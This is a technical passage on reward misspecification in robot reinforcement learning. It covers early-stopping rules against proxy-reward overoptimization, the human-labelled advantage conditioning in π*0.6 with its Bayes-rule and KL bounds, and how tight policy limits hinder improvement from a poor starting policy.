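Karwowski and colleagues stop training when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below a threshold. The threshold is sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector, where θ is the largest angle the developer thinks might separate the two rewards. In this example, the vector (2, 1) has length 2.24 and the angle is 53 degrees, so the threshold is 1.79. The proxy gains 2.24 per unit at first but only 1 per unit after x reaches its limit, so the rule stops training when x reaches that limit, which is exactly the right point.

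They tested the rule on grid worlds and other small decision problems. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and early stopping prevented every such fall. However, the rule often stopped training too early, and it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also needs a reliable estimate of θ, because the guarantee no longer holds if the real angle is larger than the estimate.

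Early stopping works only if the harm comes later than the benefit. It would not have solved the drawer robot's problem, because the harm and the benefit rose together. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty merely acted like early stopping, and a penalty that does so has the same weakness.

### A working robot with human success labels

π*0.6, the Physical Intelligence system described earlier, has folded laundry in real homes and made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. It does not use a general-purpose reward model to decide whether a rollout succeeded. People provide that label, and the entire reward follows from it. The robot loses 1 at every step until the rollout ends, and a failure brings a large additional penalty.

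Amin and colleagues judge which actions helped by changes in the output of the value function, the network that estimates how many steps remain until success. Suppose the network predicts 100 remaining steps and, 50 steps later, predicts 30. The robot is on course to finish in 80 steps in total, so its actions saved 20. If the robot instead drops a cup and the prediction rises to 120, its actions added 70 steps.

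Each action in the training data has a positive label if this saving exceeds a threshold for the task, and a negative label otherwise. The policy learns to imitate all the recorded actions, with the label as an extra input. When the robot is operating, the input always includes the words "Advantage: positive", so the policy favours the kinds of action that helped before.

This method limits how far the policy can move in one round. By Bayes' rule, in any given situation,

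P(action | positive) = P(action) × P(positive | action) / P(positive)

If 40% of the recorded actions in a situation are positive, no action can become more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as frequent, and the KL divergence is at most ln 2.5, or 0.92 nats. These limits apply to a policy that learns the labelled data perfectly. Amin and colleagues evaluate their robots by success and speed, so their results don't show how close their policies come to these limits. Their method can also amplify the label's effect beyond these limits, but they warn that strong amplification can make the robot move aggressively.

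The limit applies to actions, so the robot may still reach new states, as with the sliding cup. But people label what happens there, and the next round of training includes these rollouts, so the behaviour that counts as familiar changes over time. The developers restart both networks from their pretrained versions in every round, which they found helps to prevent drift.

This was enough to change specific behaviour substantially. In one test, a shirt counted as correctly folded only if its collar faced up, and the starting policy often failed. After two rounds of 600 rollouts each, the robot succeeded 97% of the time, without additional demonstrations or human corrections. In another test, also without corrections, two rounds of 300 rollouts on each task's own data raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50%.

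The cup-stacking experiment showed that human labels are not enough to ensure such results. Its reward also included Robometer's progress score, whereas π*0.6 estimates progress from the outcomes that people labelled. The value function in π*0.6 can still misjudge individual actions, but a policy that exploits such an error and fails at the task will get failure labels in the next round.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the two systems also differ in their policies, tasks and amount of data. Amin and colleagues still rely on people to reset the scene.

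### When the starting policy is poor

A tight limit protects a good policy from a bad reward, but it can also keep a bad policy bad. Suppose success is the only outcome that matters and the limit on χ² is 1. A reference policy with a success rate of q can then reach at most q + √(q(1 − q)):

| Success rate before training | Highest success rate within the limit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 40% |
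| 1% | 11% |
| 0% | 0% |

A robot that never succeeds can't improve at all under this limit, even if its reward model is perfect. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their formula can't guarantee a gain if every improvement requires a state or action that the reference policy never produces. They also construct cases in which a better policy uses only familiar states and actions, but the formula still doesn't show that it is better.

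The SOLE-R1 robots are an extreme case because they began with random actions. Keeping them close to that behaviour would have prevented them from learning the 24 tasks on which they reached 50% success, so their developers had to rely on the reward model being accurate far from the starting policy.

Amin and colleagues also tried PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, on their laundry data. They had to restrict its updates tightly to keep training stable, and the resulting policy performed much worse than π*0.6. The tight restriction may be one reason. Another may be that PPO normally learns from fresh rollouts, while this test used data that other policies had collected.

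Demonstrations can improve the starting policy before any limit applies. Amin and colleagues note that their robots explore little on their own, which is reasonable only because the starting policy already acts sensibly. When it doesn't, an operator can take over and demonstrate what to do. The method labels these corrections as positive and adds them to the training data, so the robot can learn from actions it would never have tried.
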